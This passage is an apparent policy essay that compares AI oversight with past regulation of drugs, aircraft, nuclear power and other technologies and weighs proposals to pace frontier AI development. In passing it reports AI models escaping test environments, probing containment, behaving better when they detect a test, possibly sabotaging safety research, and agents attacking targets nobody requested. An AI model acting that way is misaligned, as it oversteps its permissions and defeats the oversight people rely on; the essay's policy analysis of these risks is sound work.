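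That agreement broke down when people began to shop and bank online. The government still classed strong encryption as a munition, so US companies could not freely sell it abroad, though foreign rivals could. A National Academies study concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and within a few years legislation and free-speech lawsuits had helped end most of the controls.

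Vermeer thinks the export controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But determined users got it anyway, including those the agency presumably worried about most. To satisfy the controls, engineers also built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to that practice in 2023.

The published encryption thresholds that De Mooy praises were fair to companies, but they did not make the policy work. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any rule that depends on stopping the spread of software or model weights. His warning applies strongly to published weights but less to weights that a developer keeps secret. A programmer could write encryption software from a published paper, but nobody can rebuild a frontier model without enormous computing power.

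### Medicines after thalidomide

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Nobody had properly tested whether it could harm an unborn child. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, the drug had injured about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom were born with malformed limbs.

Few of thalidomide's victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the US distributor for better evidence. She had to keep asking because, under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the agency did not object within a fixed period. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the agency's approval before selling a drug and to prove in controlled trials that it worked. De Mooy's proposal to let developers release a model when government reviewers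 run out of time would bring back something close to the 1938 rule.

The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the new law passed in 1962 and only about 16 a year in the rest of the decade. He calculated that patients lost far more from the good drugs the law kept out than they gained by avoiding useless ones. He also had a point about thalidomide, since Kelsey had stopped it under the old law, which already required evidence of safety.

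There are three good replies:

- The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962.
- Research also became less productive in Britain, which had milder rules. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, which suggests that regulation explains part of the decline but not all of it.
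- Useless drugs were common. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products that it had approved before 1962, it found about 30% of them ineffective.

Peltzman also assumes in his calculations that doctors and patients soon notice when a drug does not work. That is plausible for a headache pill, but it is a poor assumption for a rare catastrophe, because there may be no clear evidence of the danger until the disaster happens.

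Part of the delay in approving drugs came from a lack of staff, not from the tests. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines, and approval times roughly halved within a decade. An AI testing agency could copy that arrangement, provided the companies did not choose their own examiners.

An opinion article in the Observer uses medicines to argue that AI laboratories should continue research at full speed and face strict tests only before public release. This is sensible for misuse by customers. But an AI model can pose risks before release, unlike an untested pill in a locked cupboard. The OpenAI model that reached a public chatbot in September was still in training. The analogy is also weakened by how quickly AI changes. A drug company tests one fixed molecule for years and then sells it for decades, whereas Hong and colleagues'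 laboratory trial was out of date by the time they published it.

### Aircraft

Aviation is the best evidence that an industry can grow rapidly under heavy safety checks. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Flying became roughly 39 times safer while it grew into a mass industry. Better engines and navigation account for much of the improvement, so certification was not the only cause.

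The airline industry learned systematically from its mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. NASA has since run a confidential system in which crews from every airline report near misses. AI developers have no equivalent system, and a company that discovers how a model escaped its test environment has no duty to tell its rivals.

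The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a system can decay. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus when it added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it did not tell pilots about the software. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The agency's internal analysis then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

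The Federal Aviation Administration had far more legal power over Boeing than anyone now has over an AI developer, yet it still relied too much on the company's account of the 737 MAX. This supports giving AI evaluators private access to staff and original records. The case also shows that rushing can cause delays, since the grounding set Boeing back longer than adding a second sensor could have.

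Aircraft are easier to check than AI in one important respect. An AI model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, whereas inspection does not affect how much a wing bends.

### Nuclear power

Engineers knew from the start that a reactor could overheat and release radioactive material, and governments required operators to get a license before running one. The result is an industry with a few famous accidents and a low death rate. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from accidents, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution.

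The Three Mile Island accident (1979) killed nobody directly. Chernobyl (1986) killed about 30 people within months, and UN agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed. After Fukushima (2011), Japan attributed one death to radiation, while more than 2,000 people died from the effects of evacuation and displacement. A badly planned emergency response can therefore do more harm than the radiation it is meant to protect people from, which is another reason to rehearse withdrawing an AI model.

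Critics say that regulation made reactors unaffordable and so kept coal plants running. This matters because Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by 2009. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of American plants, largely by forcing builders to redo finished work. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes only part of the increase to safety rules. It traces more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising labour, and reports very low productivity on building sites. Changing rules may have caused some of those soft costs, so the two explanations overlap. Costs appear to have fallen in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly.

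The practical lesson is to set requirements before construction starts and change them only for strong reasons. That is harder for AI, because a new training method can make a rule obsolete within months. Methods of showing that a system is safe may not transfer easily either. Nuclear operators, car makers and aircraft makers all use safety cases, but *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) finds few attempts to write them for AI in such industries, and the examples it cites are for hypothetical systems.

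### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974 leading scientists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments. Paul Berg, who organised the appeal, later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume the work under restrictions.

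US guidelines followed in 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, an approach later adapted for the proposed AI hazard scale. As experience grew and the feared microbes did not appear, officials relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. The FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982. The pause did little harm, and the restrictions did not become permanent, though opponents of AI rules often fear that such restrictions will. Some biologists later thought they had overreacted, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1974.

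Vermeer attributes the success to a small community that agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions. Neither condition held for editing human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, despite public warnings and his country's regulations. Other researchers had known of his work and not stopped him. AI today looks more like embryo editing, with many more participants, much more money and open disagreement about the danger.

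Admirers of Asilomar tend to leave out the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had begun shortly before the conference and would use the techniques discussed there. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus, but norms shared among scientists did not bind a state that nobody could inspect.

### The Manhattan Project

Trump administration officials have compared the Genesis Mission in scale to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025). The Manhattan Project had one goal, a working atomic bomb, and reached it in three years for about $2 billion. But the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for officials to identify at least 20 scientific challenges, from semiconductors to fusion, and makes much of the work "subject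 to available appropriations". The mission is closer to a large research programme than to a crash programme, which is probably for the best, because a crash programme works well only when everyone can tell whether it has succeeded.

The Manhattan Project took safety seriously in places. In 1942 its physicists asked whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance had exceeded about three in a million. If so, he set one of the first numerical limits on the risk of a global catastrophe. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, said there was never any such probability, because the physics showed that ignition was impossible. AI developers cannot settle their worst fears this way, because they have no theory from which to calculate whether a model will escape control.

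In other areas, the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety. It set radiation limits and monitored its workers, but it did not warn or evacuate the people who lived near the first test, and its doctors injected patients with plutonium without proper consent. Two physicists died after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946. The original reason for haste was fear of a German bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had none, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. The others had arguments for staying because the war with Japan continued, but the project still shows that a race can continue after the original reason for it is gone.

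The Manhattan Project's lead was short. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb in 1949. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes that key ideas will leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. He therefore rejects racing ahead and leaving safety work until just before the finish, because rivals would be close behind by then.

In 1946 the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union refused, seeing the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, much as the Chinese government now sees Amodei's proposals. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. The treaty worked better than many expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever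 acquired it.

Such results explain why the UN secretary-general has suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Inspectors could count chips as they now count nuclear material, but they could not count copies of a model. Many more companies also have an ordinary commercial reason to own chips than ever had to own plutonium.

### Where AI breaks the analogies

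For encryption, the table judges the harm that the restrictions caused, because the restrictions were what failed.

| Case | Could people see the harm early? | Could they reverse it? | Who bore it? | Could anyone test before use? | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Yes, by 1922 | Blood levels fell, but brain damage and polluted soil remain | Workers, then children everywhere | Yes, but nobody ran long independent studies | Many uses, so no single harm to measure |
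| CFCs | No, not until 1974 | Mostly, over many decades | Everyone, including later generations | Not with the science of the time | Copies do not break down |
| Internet | Only in part | Partly, at rising cost | Users and the public | Only on a small scale | Possible loss of control; developers expect grave dangers |
| Encryption controls | Yes, by 1996 at the latest | The law, yes; weak standards lingered | US companies and internet users | Hardly, as it depended on the market | Secret weights are hard to recreate, but published ones copy freely |
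| Medicines | Yes, in good trials | Sales, yes; injuries, no | Patients | Yes | Fast change, many uses, and danger during development |
| Aircraft | Often, through near misses | Regulators can ground a fleet | Passengers and crews | Mostly | Copies may be out of reach, and a model may recognise a test |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Not for decades in the worst cases | Workers and neighbours | Components, yes; severe accidents, hardly | A model does not stay on one site |
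| Recombinant DNA | Scientists suspected harm that did not appear | An escape might have been permanent | Potentially everyone | Yes, in contained laboratories | Faster change and far more money at stake |
| Manhattan Project | Yes | No | Civilians in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, workers, people near test sites | The bomb, yes; its political effects, no | No fixed goal, and copying needs no uranium |

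Free copying of AI models undermines every policy that relies on recalling a product or counting a material, although regulators could still take a model out of service, as they ground aircraft, if its weights have not been leaked or released. AI's wide range of uses weakens the comparison with medicines most, because there is no equivalent of a trial for one illness when millions of people use a model for purposes its developer never considered. Regulators can partly get around this by testing for a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe and leaving ordinary uses to the agencies that already oversee them.

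AI changes quickly, which weakens the comparison with every earlier technology that was checked before release, because those regulators had years to learn how one design failed. Possible loss of control is the hardest feature of AI to find in an earlier technology. Recombinant DNA comes closest, because its scientists feared that what they were studying might escape the laboratory, and they set containment rules before continuing the research instead of waiting for a product to approve. The comparison is still limited, because AI models can search for weaknesses in their containment and have already found several, which microbes do not do.

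## Should the pace of frontier development itself be limited?

The biologists who met at Asilomar had time to agree on rules because their microbes were not becoming more capable in the meantime. AI developers have less time. A safety framework deals with one model at a time, and it works only if the developer can finish its tests and safeguards before the next model makes them out of date. Suppose a company builds a much better model every year and needs six months to study each one thoroughly. If development doubles in speed and the study still takes six months, the next model will appear just as the study ends.

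AI may be causing such a speed-up by doing some of the research that produces its successors. In full recursive self-improvement, models would do all of that research without people. This would also create a new danger, because a model with hidden aims could sabotage safety research or pass its aims on to the next model. Some researchers and executives therefore want pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast frontier capabilities advance, as well as a safety framework for each model.

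### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

The best public evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed.

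METR's main measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The acceleration is therefore more certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

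Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls and interviews, those using its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they were right and nothing else held them back, progress should have sped up far more than twofold. Either they overestimate how much AI helps, or much of their extra output does little to improve the models.

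METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data, and METR accepts that the redactions make the public rely on its judgment more than is ideal. KSL reports that METR still had enough access to conclude that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

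Even a confirmed doubling would not show that runaway progress is imminent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings strongly support the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He thinks they only moderately support the claim that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the forecasts of full automation. He points to records of real work at OpenAI and Google, where the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete has grown much more slowly than benchmarks suggested. But he has little comparable data from Anthropic, which has not released it.

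Better measurements may not arrive in time to settle this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A rule that takes effect only at a measured level of automation might therefore take effect late.

### From an open letter to an outline for a law

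On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

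The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate one. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed their proposal and said the world would at some point need to pace AI. Altman said society might need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

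Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

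He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that the second step needs government help because some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law, for example, restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

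Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have studied those dangers properly. Today's models show many of these dangers, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the Anthropic CEO's call to slow down. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse but do nothing about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins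 AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use.
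- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The government would moderate the pace of the whole industry. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that it could stop the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

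The last two principles are what separate this plan from a strict safety framework made compulsory.

### What a waiting period does

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that finishes training a model with significantly greater abilities would have to wait a set time before using it to make future models more capable. He suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has started with 14 days and may lengthen this, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety research is exempt, so staff can study the new model and use it to improve safeguards during the wait.

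Making researchers wait 90 days to use a new model delays their progress by less than 90 days, because they still have the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes their work 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it twice as fast. During the wait they do 162 days' worth of unaided work (90 × 1.8) instead of 180, and with the new model they could make up the missing 18 days in nine. But if the new model would double their speed from 2 to 4, the same wait would set them back 45 days. The delay is therefore longest when a new model adds the most, which is also when people most need time to examine it.

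These losses add up over successive models. In a simple version of the feedback loop, research speed depends only on how useful the company's best permitted model is. If *x* is that usefulness and *L* is the wait, then *x* grows at a rate of *a* × *x*(*t* − *L*), where *a* measures how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement. Usefulness then grows exponentially at a steady rate *g*, where *g* × e^(*gL*) = *a*. The table shows how long research speed would take to double under different waits, including a nine-month wait because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested one.

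| Doubling time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days | With nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.3 months | 13.9 months | 17.2 months |
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.2 months | 7.8 months | 10.7 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.0 months | 2.4 months | 4.3 months |

The calculation leaves out chips and human researchers, so it exaggerates how much AI speeds up its own development. It still shows that Anthropic's 14-day wait barely slows research at close to the present pace. A 90-day wait would more than halve the speed of a very fast feedback loop, but research speed would still double about every two and a half months. The wait is therefore more useful for guaranteeing inspection time than for slowing research.

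Fourteen days is short even for an inspection. METR needed 11 weeks to study Anthropic's acceleration, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not within Anthropic's 14-day wait.

### Six weeks from a lead of six to 12 months

Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff have already moved to safety and security work, and over 100 more are due to follow.

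*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". He thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. A six-week wait is about 12% of a 12-month lead and 23% of a six-month one. The real loss of lead time is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models and methods while it waits.

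A 90-day waiting period for every US developer would have a similar effect. If research speed would otherwise double in a year, the simple calculation above gives a loss of about seven weeks of progress a year. The United States could sustain that loss for a while, but not indefinitely if Chinese developers kept up their own pace.

Chinese companies might not catch up if American companies slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei would also tighten export controls and block China's remote access to data centres.

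### Preparing to slow down, or starting now

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is less sure than Amodei that a slowdown would do more good than harm. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, look for measures that would be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless. They accept a measure only if it does the following:

- targets work that could cause serious and irreversible harm
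- barely slows the spread of existing AI
- costs little or brings clear benefits in any case
- does not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage
- does not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

Fist and colleagues propose 23 measures covering transparency, government expertise, risk management, ways to verify agreements, resilience, competition with China and diplomacy. They want companies to publish more about how far their research is automated, but would make disclosure compulsory only for matters such as risk management and incidents. If pacing became necessary, the government would set thresholds for dangerous levels of automation. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safer work or to spreading the AI it already has. They also worry that an unprepared government might respond to public anger with a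 cruder measure, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, think the government could start limiting the pace of frontier development with almost no preparation. They spent less than a week on their four options and call them tentative. The simplest is to temporarily halt all improvement in frontier capabilities.

Another proposal would control how companies use their computing power. For example, at least 70% might go to running models for customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company would gain little from disguising capabilities work that it would have to publish. The Institute for Progress favours a similar shift of resources,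 but through incentives instead of a fixed rule.

The remaining options are to allow AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, or to cap the risk each company creates. Lifland and colleagues consider a cap the best system in principle but the hardest to run well. Their example limit is a 1% existential risk per month, which compounds to about 11% a year (1 − 0.99^12). Most people would want a far lower limit, and nobody can yet estimate such a risk accurately enough to enforce a cap.

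The Institute for Progress has the better plan for the next few months, because its measures make every later option easier. But preparation has to include deciding what would trigger a slowdown, because otherwise a government could keep preparing until it was too late.

### Could anyone enforce a speed limit?

Outsiders cannot confirm even Anthropic's voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already told investors in an October share prospectus that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is more likely to be real, but the disclosure doesn't show that the time was well spent.

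The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and better training methods often improve both safety and capability. A company could also label a new model a minor update, or use an unfinished version before the 14 days begin. A law would need to cover unfinished versions, count small improvements together, and stop companies from avoiding the wait by training an older model on the new one's outputs.

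Embedded evaluators could check computer logs to see which models researchers used and for what. They would have much more trouble finding a project that a company had hidden from them, so whistleblower protection and penalties would matter as much as access. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips, but a waiting period restricts the use of a finished model, and that use leaves less evidence.

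### Who would hold the power?

Under Amodei's plan, a qualified agency could extend the waiting period. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. The Commerce Department's sudden action against Anthropic in June shows that this concern is reasonable. Amodei does want a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but the law should also limit how often the agency can extend a wait and require it to publish its reasons each time.

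Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but does not want a company in Anthropic's position to set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay, and an industry-wide slowdown could preserve the leader's position.

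The waiting period itself would protect incumbents less than these critics fear. If it covered only models well beyond the existing frontier, a company catching up would not have to wait.

Anthropic's lobbying is a better reason for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, agrees with much of the November essay, but he says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that the only federal bill the company has backed did none of what Amodei describes. That draft, from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* puts that threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities. Anthropic could show he means it by publicly supporting a bill that contains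 all five principles.

### The case for a halt

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The doubling times above support his view if AI's feedback loop becomes strong, since the loop would still run very fast even with a 90-day wait. Amodei's fifth principle could slow the loop further, but he has not said what abilities would trigger the principle or what safeguards would be enough.

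Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one by one is bound to fail, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They warn that companies would continue as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Their objection also applies to the risk cap that their colleagues consider ideal, but not to a halt, which requires no judgment about individual models.

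The ban and pause that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose would give the most protection if the danger is as near as they believe, and a halt to large training runs would be easier to check than a waiting period. But a country that halted alone would eventually lose its lead, and a worldwide halt would require more trust between the United States and China than exists. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show whether he rejects a pause mainly because of competition or because he thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risk.

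A sensible compromise would be to require a waiting period now and agree in advance on what would turn it into a halt. A halt could begin if a model can do AI research without people, or if evaluators cannot establish that a model is not sabotaging their tests. The waiting period would also give governments practice in checking how companies use their models, which any larger agreement would require.

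### After the November elections

Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said through a spokesperson that AI will be a top priority for their new majority. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) interviewed two academics who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may cooperate.

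Cohen is probably right about a speed limit, because Trump has rejected the whole idea of a slowdown. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were also received coldly outside Anthropic. A compulsory waiting period is therefore unlikely while Trump is president, unless a serious incident changes his mind.

Parthasarathy's optimism is more plausible for narrower measures. Incident reporting and disclosure of automated research already have Republican sponsors or negotiators, and these measures would give a later government much of the information it would need to limit the pace of AI development. States could also go further, provided Congress does not override their laws.

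The new majorities in Congress will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that they subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read METR's full report of about 100 pages, including the evidence on bottlenecks that Anthropic redacted from the public version.
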